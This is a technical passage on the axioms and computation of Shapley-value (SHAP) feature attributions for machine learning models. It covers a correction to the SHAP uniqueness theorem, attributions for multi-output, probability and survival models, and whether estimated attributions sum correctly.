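Additivity is convenient for proofs but hard to justify as a requirement on explanations. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced both additivity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity, which has a clearer meaning. It requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, the player's share is also at least as large in v. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. He published the result in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*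 (1985), where he recommended the value for problems such as cost allocation, in which the underlying game can change.

The proof uses strong monotonicity only to show that a feature with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same attribution in both. In the game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every feature 0. A dummy's marginal contributions in any other game are also all 0, so it gets 0 there too. In a multiple of one unanimity game, symmetry and efficiency then give the remaining features equal shares, as before.

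Young extends the result to larger games by induction on the number of terms. If a term doesn't involve feature i, removing it leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so i's attribution is the same as in the game with fewer terms, where it is already known. Features that appear in every term are interchangeable, so they have equal attributions, which by efficiency must sum to whatever is left. Young's 1982 proof covers only games where two separate coalitions never lose value by joining, which takes extra care, but the same idea works without that restriction.

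In the house example, the garden appears in two terms, 20u_{G} and 10u_{A,G}, and the size appears in 30u_{A} and 10u_{A,G}. To find the attribution for size, keep only its two terms, which are worth 40 in total. In this smaller game, the garden appears only in 10u_{A,G}, so it gets 5. The station is a dummy and gets 0, so by efficiency the size gets 40 − 5 = 35.

On some restricted classes of games, strong monotonicity also rules out alternatives to the Shapley value that Shapley's own axioms allow. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that those axioms do not single out his value when we consider only games in which every added player strictly raises the value. Such games have no dummies, so equal division satisfies all four axioms. But equal division violates strong monotonicity, because one player's share can change when only another player's contributions have changed.

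### The missing axiom in the SHAP theorem

Lundberg and Lee adapted Young's theorem to explanations of models. Their consistency property is strong monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They added missingness, which gives zero attribution to any feature missing from the input. They stated in Theorem 1 that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They left out symmetry because they believed it followed from consistency.

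Van Batenburg shows that efficiency and consistency don't determine the individual attributions without symmetry. His counterexample is a two-feature model whose value is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are 1.5 each. If feature 2 is instead always added first, it gets 1 − 0 = 1 and feature 1 gets 3 − 1 = 2. These attributions still sum to 3. They are also consistent, because each is one of the feature's own marginal contributions and can't fall if none of those contributions falls. According to van Batenburg, the error in Lundberg and Lee's proof is that it swaps the two features partway through, which already assumes symmetry.

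The three properties allow even stranger rules. We could calculate SHAP values for every house model, then add 100 to the size's attribution and subtract 100 from the garden's. This rule would give the garden −100 even in a model that ignores gardens. For our house it gives 135, −75 and 5, which still add up to 65. Missingness doesn't apply because no feature is missing, and consistency only compares a feature's attributions between models, so adding the same constant in every model doesn't affect it.

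The SHAP values are unaffected, since they satisfy symmetry. But Lundberg and Lee were wrong to conclude that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey repeats the original theorem without the correction.

Adding symmetry back creates a contradiction if it also applies to missing features. Suppose the second of two features is missing from the input, and the value is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both. Missingness requires the second feature's attribution to be 0. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires the first's to be 0 as well, but local accuracy requires it to be 1.

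Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present and to coalitions of those features. Under his repaired theorem, exactly one explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and the two restricted properties. This explanation gives the present features their Shapley values in the game among themselves and gives the missing features zero. He proves the theorem by turning the model into a game whose players are the present features and applying Young's theorem. If no feature is missing, the restrictions make no difference.

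### Is efficiency enough?

In a section called "Efficiency is all you need", Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that these uniqueness theorems do little to justify an explanation, because the axioms don't help to choose the value function. They consider efficiency the most important axiom because it connects the attributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. Choosing among rules that satisfy it means choosing how to summarise 2ⁿ coalition values in n numbers. They suggest that SHAP appeals mainly because it splits up a prediction, and less because of the particular way it averages.

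In one example, another efficient rule seems to do better than Shapley values at dividing the variance of a model's output. The model is X₁ + X₂, and it ignores a third feature that has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The Shapley values give X₁ a share of 0.30, X₂ 0.50 and the ignored feature 0.20. A rule called proportional marginal effects gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of shares sum to 1. The proportional rule isn't additive, so requiring all of Shapley's axioms would rule it out.

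This is a good argument against treating the Shapley value as the only legitimate choice, but efficiency alone isn't enough, because it also allows the attributions based on the alphabet. The Weber and Harsanyi sets, which Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend as starting points for new rules, already require the dummy axiom and linearity.

Symmetry matters when whoever produces the explanation has an interest in the result. Suppose a hiring model's output is the exclusive-or of an applicant's sex and one other feature, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With a fixed order, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets the whole ±1/2. A company could put sex first and report that it had no effect, and the attributions would still add up exactly. Symmetry rules this out by giving each feature ±1/4. Someone with a good reason to treat features unequally, such as knowledge of which ones cause which,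 can still choose an order but should report it along with the background.

Consistency is useful for comparing versions of a model. Without it, a feature's attribution could fall after retraining even though the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in the new model.

Additivity is more useful in practice than its abstract form suggests. Averaging the explanations of a forest's trees depends on it, as do Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals. An analyst looking for unused features in a single variance calculation probably doesn't need it.

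## Models with several outputs

Many models return several numbers at once. Suppose the house model also predicts how many weeks the house will take to sell:

f² = 12 + 4A − 2G − 6T

Superscripts on f, v and φ now number the outputs, so the price is f¹. The average house in the background takes 10 weeks to sell, and ours should take 8. This formula is linear and the features are independent, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean.

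| | Price | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 245 | 10 |
| A | 35 | 2 |
| G | 25 | −1 |
| T | 5 | −3 |
| Prediction | 310 | 8 |

Both columns add up. In general, if f returns m numbers, then v(S) is a list of m expected outputs, and each attribution φ_i is also a list of m numbers. The telescoping proof only adds, subtracts and averages, so it works for lists as well as for single numbers. Biccari and colleagues state the result for every model f with m outputs and every input x:

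φ_1 + φ_2 + ... + φ_n = f(x) − E[f(X)]

For a model with m outputs, the efficiency property gives m separate equations, one for each output. The documentation of SHAP's Python library also gives the rule separately for each output. The library returns an array with one axis for the explained inputs, one for the features and one for the outputs. For a given input and output, the sum over the features equals that output's deviation from its expected value. Summing over the outputs instead can add values that have different units.

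### Can credit move between outputs?

SHAP calculates the attributions for each output, price or selling time, from that output alone. It isn't obvious that a fair rule has to work this way. The two outputs may come from the same neural network and share intermediate calculations, so one might want a joint rule in which the attributions for one output also depend on the other.

Biccari and colleagues extend Shapley's four axioms directly to lists of numbers. A feature is a dummy if it adds nothing to any output of any coalition, two features are interchangeable if they contribute equally to every output, and efficiency has to hold for each output. They prove in their rigidity theorem that, under these axioms, the attributions for an output depend only on that output's value function and so must be its ordinary Shapley values.

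The proof uses the unanimity games again. Take a game that exists only in output 1, where a coalition is worth (1, 0) if it contains all of R and (0, 0) otherwise. By the dummy axiom and symmetry, as before, the features outside R get (0, 0) and those in R all get the same pair a. Efficiency requires

|R| × a = (1, 0)

So a is (1/|R|, 0). The second entry is zero because the members of R must all receive the same amount for output 2, and those amounts must sum to zero.

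Additivity extends the result from these games and their counterparts in output 2 to every value function, as it does with one output. In the house example, size and garden have a joint dividend of (10, 0), so each gets (5, 0) from it.

Efficiency alone would not be enough. Let v² be the value function for selling time, shifted so that the empty coalition is worth 0, and consider this rule for the price:

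new φ_i¹ = φ_i(v¹) + φ_i(v²) − v²(N)/n

The two added terms sum to zero over the features, so they don't change the total of the price attributions. If we include the colour of the front door as a fourth feature that affects neither output, v²(N)/n is −2/4 = −0.5. The price attributions become 37.5 for the size, 24.5 for the garden, 2.5 for the station and 0.5 for the door. They still sum to 65, but the door's attribution is not zero, even though it doesn't affect the price. The rule satisfies symmetry and additivity, so only the dummy axiom excludes it.

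Without any one of the other three axioms, outputs can mix too:

- Without efficiency, we could simply add each feature's selling-time attribution to its price attribution, for a total of 63.
- Without symmetry, we could take the joint price dividend of 10 and use it to give the size an extra week and the garden one week less. The selling-time attributions would still sum to −2.
- Without additivity, we could divide each output equally among all the features that affect at least one output. A feature that affects only the selling time would then get a share of the price.

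Biccari and colleagues accept that joint explanations are possible if we give up an axiom, but often we don't need to. A seller who loses 2 thousand for every week of waiting cares about f¹ − 2f². By linearity, the attributions for this combination are 35 − 4 = 31 for the size, 25 + 2 = 27 for the garden and 5 + 6 = 11 for the station. They sum to 69, the difference between this house's 294 and the average of 225.

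### An experiment with shared and separate networks

Biccari and colleagues trained neural networks on blood measurements and other clinical data from 15,931 samples. One network predicted age, sex and a metabolic risk score called MetSCORE together. Three other networks of the same design each predicted one of these targets. The researchers approximated SHAP values for all four networks with DeepExplainer, using 100 background samples, and compared how important each feature was to each prediction.

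| Target | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 0.974 | 0.864 |

The shared network took 89 seconds to train, compared with 249 for the three separate networks. It was slightly less accurate, explaining 62% of the variance in age instead of 65%, but accuracy on the other two targets barely fell. This is evidence that joint training can save time without changing the explanations much.

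The experiment applies one attribution rule to different models, and that rule already treats each output separately. The theorem concerns different rules applied to the same model, so the experiment doesn't test it. If the shared network had relied on completely different features, the similarities would have been low, but the theorem would still be true.

A second result in the paper is more relevant to the comparison. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their SHAP values for any feature differ by at most 2ε. For example, if two price models' predictions always agree to within 3, their attributions for each feature agree to within 6. Biccari and colleagues use this bound to explain the high similarities. Their explanation is plausible, but the bound depends on the largest gap between the models' predictions, which can be large even when the models are similarly accurate.

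### Class probabilities

A classifier's class probabilities, unlike outputs such as price and selling time, always sum to 1, so each feature's attributions sum to zero across the classes.

Suppose a model predicts whether the buyer of a house will be a family, a couple or an investor. Its average probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and for one house it predicts 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Two features account for the differences.

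| | Family | Couple | Investor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Size | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Garden | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

Each column adds up by efficiency, but the rows of attributions sum to zero for a different reason. For every coalition, the expected probabilities of the three classes sum to 1, so a feature that joins can make one class more likely only by making others less likely. Its marginal contributions to the three classes therefore sum to zero, and so do their averages, which are the feature's attributions.

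With two classes, the attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other. The SHAP library still returns both sets for a scikit-learn random forest classifier, although the second set adds no information.

Attributions can also explain why the model favours one class over another. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial language, points out that a feature's attribution for the difference between two class probabilities is the difference between its attributions for the two classes. For a family rather than a couple, the size gets 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25 and the garden gets 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. These add up to 0.45, which is how much the gap between the two probabilities grew, from 0.05 to 0.50. The garden is nearly as important as the size for this gap, though it was only half as important for the family class alone.

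*Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) objects that explaining the classes one at a time ignores that their probabilities form a single distribution. It instead gives each feature a set of positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. It combines these sets by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the products to sum to 1. For example, a feature with (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) doubles the odds of a family relative to either other class. Combined with the base probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it gives about 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18. A feature with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) changes nothing.

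This method satisfies its own version of efficiency, with that multiplication in place of addition, and the paper proves that its attributions are unique. It doesn't contradict the rigidity theorem, because taking logarithms of the ratios between classes turns the multiplication into ordinary addition, and on that scale the method also treats each coordinate separately. So the theorem rules out mixing outputs only after someone has chosen the outputs and how to add them.

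### Log-odds and probabilities

Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, then use the logistic function to convert the total to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 1/2 and has no upper or lower limit. By default, the SHAP library explains a two-class XGBoost model in log-odds but a scikit-learn random forest in probabilities, so charts of the two models can use different units even when the data is the same.

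Attributions that sum to the change in log-odds generally don't sum to the change in probability when we convert them one at a time. Suppose the base value is −2 in log-odds and two features contribute +2 and +1, so the prediction is +1. In probabilities, the base is 0.12 and the prediction is 0.73, a change of 0.61. Adding only the first feature to the base gives log-odds of 0, or a probability of 0.50, an increase of 0.38. Adding only the second gives −1, or 0.27, an increase of 0.15. These increases sum to 0.53, which leaves 0.08 of the change unexplained.

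The missing 0.08 comes from an interaction between the two features that the logistic function creates. The curve is steeper where the probability is near 1/2 than where it is near 0 or 1, so each feature's effect on the probability depends on the other feature. If we measure from a single reference input with log-odds of −2, the Shapley values for the probability split the 0.08 equally and give 0.42 and 0.19, which have the correct total. To get the probability from log-odds attributions, we have to add them all to the base value before converting the sum, as SHAP's documentation warns.

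A shortcut that also keeps the total is to multiply both log-odds attributions by the same factor, 0.61/3, which gives 0.41 and 0.20. Chen and colleagues rescaled log-odds attributions from TreeSHAP to probabilities and found that the overall ranking of features changed. This can happen even if rescaling preserves the order within each prediction, because the factor varies between predictions. A feature loses importance if it mostly affects predictions that are already near-certain.

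#### When the scales disagree

The ranking of features can also reverse within a single prediction. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a made-up model whose log-odds rise by 1 if feature A is positive and by 100 if feature B exceeds 1.5. For an input where both features are 0, neither increase applies. In log-odds, A gets −0.506 and B gets −6, because the input misses the increase of 100 that about 6% of the background receives. In probabilities, A gets −0.113 and B only −0.027. B ranks below A here because its increase can't raise a probability above 1 and few inputs receive it.

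Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that a feature's attributions for a model's score and for the corresponding probability can differ even in sign. They studied models that add two independent, normally distributed features to a constant and convert the score to a probability. When both features are at their means and the constant is positive, both attributions are zero for the score but positive for the probability.

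To see why, take a score of 1 + x₁ + x₂, where the features have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. Suppose the model converts the score to a probability with the cumulative normal distribution, which is S-shaped like the logistic function. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.84. The average probability over the background is only 0.66, because unusually low scores reduce the probability by more than unusually high ones raise it. Learning that a feature is average makes such extreme scores less likely, which raises the expected probability. The two features therefore get attributions of +0.14 and +0.05, which sum to the difference of 0.18 before rounding.

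We also can't convert a base value from one scale to the other, because the average score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.84, but the average probability is 0.66.

Kumar and Chandran considered a third output, the decision to accept or reject, which is 1 if the score is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Its attributions jump at the threshold. When a tiny change in the input flips the decision from reject to accept, v(N) rises from 0 to 1 while the other coalition values barely change. Since v(N) enters every Shapley value with weight 1/n, each of the two features gains 1/2, even one whose value hasn't changed. They conclude that a model has no single Shapley explanation, because the explanation depends on which output is being explained.

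#### Choosing a scale

SHAP's notebook recommends log-odds for measuring evidence and probabilities for measuring how much the chance of an outcome changes. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes about thirteen times as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as going from 50% to 60%, but it changes the probability only a fifth as much.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) argues for log-odds with an example from medical triage. A note contains two warning signs that largely duplicate each other. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so attributions on the probability scale make the sign look unimportant. This is a good reason to use log-odds when checking what evidence a model relies on. That doesn't make the probability attributions wrong, and someone who acts on the probability may want to know that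 losing one sign would hardly change it.

For more than two classes, that paper uses the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others combined. On this scale, attributions no longer sum to zero across the classes. In the example with three kinds of buyer, the log-odds of a family rise by 1.25 from their starting value, while those of a couple and an investor fall by 0.77 and 1.10.

Even after choosing log-odds, we have to decide whether to average the log-odds directly or average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. Suppose that with some features unknown, a borrower's log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, and the log-odds of 0.74 are only 1.05. Both methods give f(x) when all the features are known, so in both cases the attributions sum exactly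 to f(x) minus the base value, but the base values and attributions differ.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the second method has a clear meaning if the model's probabilities are correct and we average them conditionally on the known features. Then v(S) is the log-odds that someone who knows only those features should assign to default, and v(S) minus the base value is the weight of evidence the features provide. Averaging the log-odds directly, as SHAP does when it explains an XGBoost model's raw output, generally gives a different result.

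### Products of two models

Insurers often predict the cost of a policy by multiplying the outputs of two models, one for the number of claims and one for the average cost of a claim. The SHAP values for an average of models are the averages of their SHAP values, but a product is harder to attribute because multiplying two sums, each with a base value and n attributions, gives many cross terms, such as the effect of age on the number of claims times the effect of the car on the average cost of a claim.

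Matthews and Hartman (2021), in *mSHAP*, proposed a fast way to share these out. Let f and g be the two models, μ_f and μ_g their average outputs, and a_i and b_i their SHAP values for feature i. The initial attribution for the product is

s_i = μ_f b_i + μ_g a_i + ½ a_i (b_1 + ... + b_n) + ½ b_i (a_1 + ... + a_n)

This splits each cross term equally between the two features involved. The s_i sum to f(x)g(x) − μ_f μ_g. But SHAP should measure from the average of the product, μ_h, and not from the product of the averages. The difference is

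α = μ_f μ_g − μ_h

which is minus the covariance of the two models' outputs. mSHAP divides α among the features in proportion to the absolute values of the s_i, so that the attributions sum to f(x)g(x) − μ_h.

The total is then exact, but the individual attributions may not be Shapley values. Suppose the expected number of claims is 0.1 + 0.1Y, where Y is 1 for a young driver, and the average claim costs 1,000 + 1,000Y + 1,000C, where C is 1 for an expensive car. Y and C are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A young driver with an expensive car has an expected cost of 0.2 × 3,000 = 600, and the average over all drivers is 325.

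| | Y | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial attributions s_i | 212.5 | 87.5 | 300 |
| mSHAP, after dividing α = −25 | 194.8 | 80.2 | 275 |
| Shapley values | 187.5 | 87.5 | 275 |

The two models' outputs are correlated only because both depend on the driver's age, so the whole correction of −25 belongs to Y, but mSHAP assigns part of it to C.

The same example shows that mSHAP lacks the consistency property, although Matthews and Hartman write that the property follows automatically from building on TreeSHAP. The marginal contributions of the car, C, to the product are 75 and 100 whether or not age affects the cost of a claim, so a consistent rule would give C the same attribution in both cases. mSHAP gives C 80.2 when age affects the cost, and the correct 87.5 when it doesn't, because α is then zero.

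In 2,520 simulated comparisons with three features, Matthews and Hartman tested four ways of dividing α among the features, all of which preserve the total. Dividing it in proportion to the attributions' absolute values gave results closest to those of KernelSHAP, which can explain the product directly. With that division, mSHAP and KernelSHAP agreed on a feature's sign 84.8% of the time and on its rank 62.5% of the time. KernelSHAP's values were themselves estimates, so errors in them may account for some of the disagreement.

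The main advantage of mSHAP is speed. Matthews and Hartman estimated that explaining predictions for five million car insurance policies with 45 features would take about 131 days on a laptop with KernelSHAP and less than three hours with mSHAP. An insurer could use mSHAP to look for patterns across policies, but I would not rely on it to rank the reasons for one customer's premium.

### Outputs that are curves

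Some medical models predict a survival curve, which gives the probability that a patient is still alive at each time. We can treat each time as a separate output, so each feature's attribution is also a curve. *SurvSHAP(t)* (2022) introduced this method, and at each time the attributions sum to the patient's predicted survival probability minus the average prediction for that time. An older method, SurvLIME, gives each feature a single number, so it can't show that a treatment lowers survival at first and raises it later. The curves take more computation because the attributions have to be calculated at many times.

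The attributions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a reference patient has a constant risk of death of 0.1 per year, and one feature doubles it. On the logarithm of the risk, the feature's attribution is ln 2, or 0.69, at every time. On the survival probability, it is −0.09 after one year, −0.23 after ten and −0.02 after forty, when hardly anyone would be alive with either risk. The attributions are exact on both scales. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* shows more generally that converting log-risks to survival probabilities can make a constant effect appear to change over time.

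## Whether computed attributions still add up

The house example needed only eight coalition values, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions. Software therefore estimates most SHAP values. Some estimation methods preserve the exact total, some force the attributions to match it, and others only come close. Even when the total is exact, the individual attributions can be wrong.

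### Sampling joining orders

The simplest method averages marginal contributions over a random sample of orders. If we draw three orders for the house, A, G, T, then A, T, G, then G, A, T, the average contributions are 33.3 for the size, 26.7 for the garden and 5 for the station. The attribution for the size is 1.7 too low and the one for the garden is 1.7 too high, but the total is still 65 because the contributions in each order telescope to 65.

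The older sampling methods that Lundberg and Lee describe draw a separate sample of feature orders for each feature, so the attributions are no longer guaranteed to add up exactly. The size contributes 30 or 40 depending on the order, and the garden 20 or 30. With one order drawn per feature, the total can be 55, 65 or 75, when it should be 65. With 100 orders per feature, it is typically off by about 0.7.

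The coalition values can be estimates too. One shortcut draws a single background house r for each order and fills in all the unknown features from it. The marginal contributions in each order then telescope to f(x) − f(r), so the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average predicted price of the houses drawn. If those predicted prices are 200, 200 and 310, the total is 73.3 instead of 65. The reconstruction identity still holds if we report their average, 236.7, as the base value. But if we draw a new background house for every marginal contribution, the intermediate values no longer cancel.

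### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions together by weighted regression. It chooses φ_0, ..., φ_n to minimise

the sum over S of π(S) × [v(S) − φ_0 − the sum of φ_i over i in S]²

with the weights, or kernel,

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit has to be exact. This forces φ_0 = v(∅) and φ_0 + φ_1 + ... + φ_n = f(x). Since a computer can't use infinite weights directly, Lundberg and Lee use these two equations to eliminate two unknowns from the regression.

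With three features, all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/3. If we fix φ_0 at 245 but don't constrain the total, least squares gives 33, 23 and 3, which sum to 59. Requiring a total of 65 adds 2 to each, giving the Shapley values of 35, 25 and 5. Lundberg and Lee offer a proof that this works in general, but Van Batenburg considers it incomplete and supplies a full one.

The constraint also applies when KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions, so it can produce a correct total from very little information. Suppose that, besides the two endpoints, we evaluate only {A} and {G}. The regression fits both perfectly with 30 for the size and 20 for the garden. The station gets the remaining 15, three times its Shapley value, although we never measured the station's effect.

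Two runs of the same procedure can even rank the features differently, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*. To reduce this variation, their ControlSHAP method also estimates Shapley values for a simple approximation of the model, using the same sampled coalitions. It can calculate the approximation's Shapley values exactly, so it can measure the error in those estimates and subtract a multiple of it from each of the model's attributions. In some cases, this reduced the variance by as much as 90% for dozens of features.

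However, ControlSHAP sets the multiple separately for each feature, which can change the sum that KernelSHAP enforces. Suppose the errors are +2 for the size and −2 for the garden, and the multiples are 0.9 and 0.5. The correction subtracts 1.8 from the size and adds 1 to the garden, so the total falls by 0.8. Using the same multiple for both would have kept the total unchanged.

### Tree models

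TreeSHAP computes each leaf's contribution directly, so it doesn't need to sample coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof of how the interventional version works. The SHAP library uses this version by default when the user supplies background data.

With a single reference input r, a coalition takes its known features from x and the rest from r. The resulting input reaches a given leaf only if the coalition includes every feature for which only x meets the leaf's conditions and excludes every feature for which only r does. The number of features to include is a, and the number to exclude is b. Counting the orders in which features can be added shows that each feature to include gets the leaf's value times (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!, and each feature to exclude gets minus the leaf's value times a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!.

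For our house and a small reference house with no garden, both near a station, the leaves contribute as follows.

| Leaf | Price | Size | Garden | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, garden | 310 | 155 | 155 | 310 |
| Large, no garden | 250 | 125 | −125 | 0 |
| Small, garden | 230 | −115 | 115 | 0 |
| Small, no garden | 210 | −105 | −105 | −210 |
| Total | | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The leaf that x reaches adds its full price, the leaf that r reaches subtracts its full price, and the contributions from the other leaves cancel out. The total is f(x) − f(r), here 310 − 210 = 100. Averaging over the background rows gives exact interventional SHAP values, apart from rounding, and summing across trees extends the result to forests and boosted models. According to SHAP's documentation, the running time grows linearly with the number of background rows.

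The path-dependent version is also exact for its own value function. The library's faster "approximate" option uses only one order of the features. According to the documentation, it puts too much weight on splits low in the tree. For a tree that splits on size, then garden, then station, the approximate option gives the marginal contributions in that order, 30, 30 and 5, which still sum to 65.

### Neural networks

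DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT by passing credit backwards through a network, or through a series of models. Suppose a unit's value changes by Δ between the reference and x, and the layer above has given it credit c. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, an input that caused a part a of the change receives

a × c / Δ

The parts add up to Δ, so the inputs together receive exactly c. The attributions for each reference therefore have the correct total, as with DeepLIFT, and DeepSHAP averages them over many references.

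The individual values are approximations, because the rule treats each non-linear step as a straight line between two points. Take a neuron that outputs 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the sum inside it rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but the output rises by only 2. The rule scales the features' contributions of 2 and 1 by 2/3, which gives 1.33 and 0.67. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, but both pairs sum to 2, the change in output.

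Each stage needs only the attributions for its own outputs, so the rule can work even when different organisations own the models. A bank can attribute part of its loan model's output to an applicant's credit score, and the company that produced the score can divide that attribution among its own model's inputs. Neither has to reveal its model to the other.

Chen and colleagues also sum the attributions of individual genes to get attributions for sets of related genes. A gene in two sets would count twice, so they rescale the results to remove the excess.

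### Closing the gap afterwards

FastSHAP trains a neural network to predict the Shapley values directly. The network's raw predictions don't have to add up, but we can correct them by giving every feature an equal share of the gap:

corrected φ_i = φ_i + [v(N) − v(∅) − (φ_1 + ... + φ_n)] / n

Suppose the network predicts attributions of 38, 24 and 6 for the house. These sum to 68, which is 3 too high, so the correction subtracts 1 from each and gives 37, 23 and 5. The attributions for size and station move closer to their Shapley values, but the one for the garden moves further away. The sum of the squared errors falls from 11 to 8. An equal correction can never increase this sum, because it moves the predictions to the nearest set of attributions with the right total, and the true Shapley values also have that total.

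Equal sharing can give credit to a dummy feature, however. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging each feature's marginal contributions to the empty coalition and to the coalition of all the other features, then sharing the gap equally among the features for which at least one of these contributions isn't zero. This takes at most 2n + 2 coalition values instead of 2ⁿ.

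For the house, the averages are already 35, 25 and 5, so there is no gap. Hiraki and colleagues prove that their rule matches SHAP whenever no joint effect involves more than two features. The rule stayed close to exact SHAP values on California house prices, with much less computation.

Interactions among three or more features can cause errors in ESENSC's individual attributions. Suppose three features together add 12 only when all three are present, and a fourth always adds 4. SHAP gives each feature 4. ESENSC starts with 6, 6, 6 and 4, which exceeds the correct total of 16 by 6. It then subtracts 1.5 from each, leaving 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The total is now correct, but the fourth feature has lost 1.5 because of an interaction that it has no part in.

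Liu and colleagues propose an estimator called EASE, which starts from a simple approximation of the value function and corrects it using sampled coalitions. They designed it to minimise the mean squared error for a broad family of values, not to preserve the total, since many of those values aren't efficient.

Corrections of this kind still preserve the total if the approximation matches v for the empty and full coalitions and all features use the same sample with the same weights. Correcting the value of an intermediate coalition then only moves credit between features, as in the counting proof.

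For example, we could start from KernelSHAP's poor estimate of 30, 20 and 15. It implies a price of 260 when only the station is known, which is 10 too high. Correcting that error lowers the station's attribution by 3.3 and raises those of the size and the garden by about 1.7 each. After correcting all six intermediate coalitions, we get 35, 25 and 5. If we instead chose a separate sample for each feature to reduce that feature's error, the total could change.

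### What a correct total can hide

If we move 10 from the size to the garden, the house's attributions become 25, 35 and 5. The garden now looks more important than the size, but the total is still 65. Accidentally swapping the two column names has the same effect. How the software calculated the attributions determines which errors a check of the total can detect.

| Method | Individual values | Total | Possible cause of a gap |
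|---|---|---|---|
| Shared orders | estimates | exact | wrong base value |
| Separate orders for each feature | estimates | approximate | too few orders |
| KernelSHAP | estimates | forced | comparison with a different output |
| TreeSHAP | exact | exact | bug or wrong output scale |
| DeepSHAP | approximations | exact | layer without a suitable rule |
| Equal correction | estimates | forced | correction towards the wrong total |

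A correct sum is almost no evidence that KernelSHAP's attributions are accurate, because the method would produce that sum even with badly chosen coalitions. When a method adjusts its attributions afterwards to correct their sum, software should report the size of the original error, which is more informative than the corrected sum.

### The check in the SHAP library

The library's explainers for trees and neural networks have an option called `check_additivity`, which is on by default. According to Seldon, the company behind the explanation library Alibi, the check for trees tests whether the SHAP values sum to the model's output minus its expected value. The tree check runs only on the raw output, which for many classifiers is in log-odds, so it doesn't cover explanations of probabilities or losses.

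When the check fails for a tree model, the software stops with an error message that includes an instruction to check that the data has the same shape as the training data. Setting `check_additivity=False` turns the check off but doesn't repair the attributions. The developers of one project that builds on SHAP did this in their tests, although the report on GitHub included a warning that the values might then be inaccurate.

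SHAP's documentation doesn't specify how large a gap the check allows. A test of the library's tree explainer, reproduced by Snyk, requires a match to within 0.000001, but the limit for users may be different. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a fix in version 0.47.1 (March 2025) for overly tight tolerances, so the same model may fail the check in one version and pass it in another.

We can easily calculate the gap by hand and compare it with the smallest attribution we want to interpret. For the house, a gap of 0.001 wouldn't matter, but a gap of 3 would make the station's attribution of 5 hard to trust.

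### Why sums fail

Some failures come from comparing the wrong numbers. The user may compare a sum in log-odds with a predicted probability, or the rows of attributions may be in a different order from the rows of predictions.

Preprocessing can cause a similar mismatch. If a pipeline standardises the data before passing it to the model, but the explainer receives the original data, the explainer's attributions won't add up to the pipeline's prediction. The built-in check may miss this because it can compare the attributions with the model's output for the same unstandardised data.

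An error in the base value produces a constant gap between the model's output and the sum of the base value and attributions. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP* documents an older case with an XGBoost model, where 2,557 predictions had a gap of 0.5 because SHAP had added the model's initial output of 0.5 to the expected value. Such an error doesn't affect the attributions. But some predictions had a gap of 0.84, which the offset can't explain.

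Other failures occur when the explainer processes a tree differently from the model. SHAP 0.52.0, released in May 2026, fixed several such problems in the GPU explainer for trees. Missing values now follow the same branch as in the original XGBoost model, and models with several classes keep a separate starting value for each class. The release also tightened the handling of categorical features, so unsupported models now raise an error as intended.

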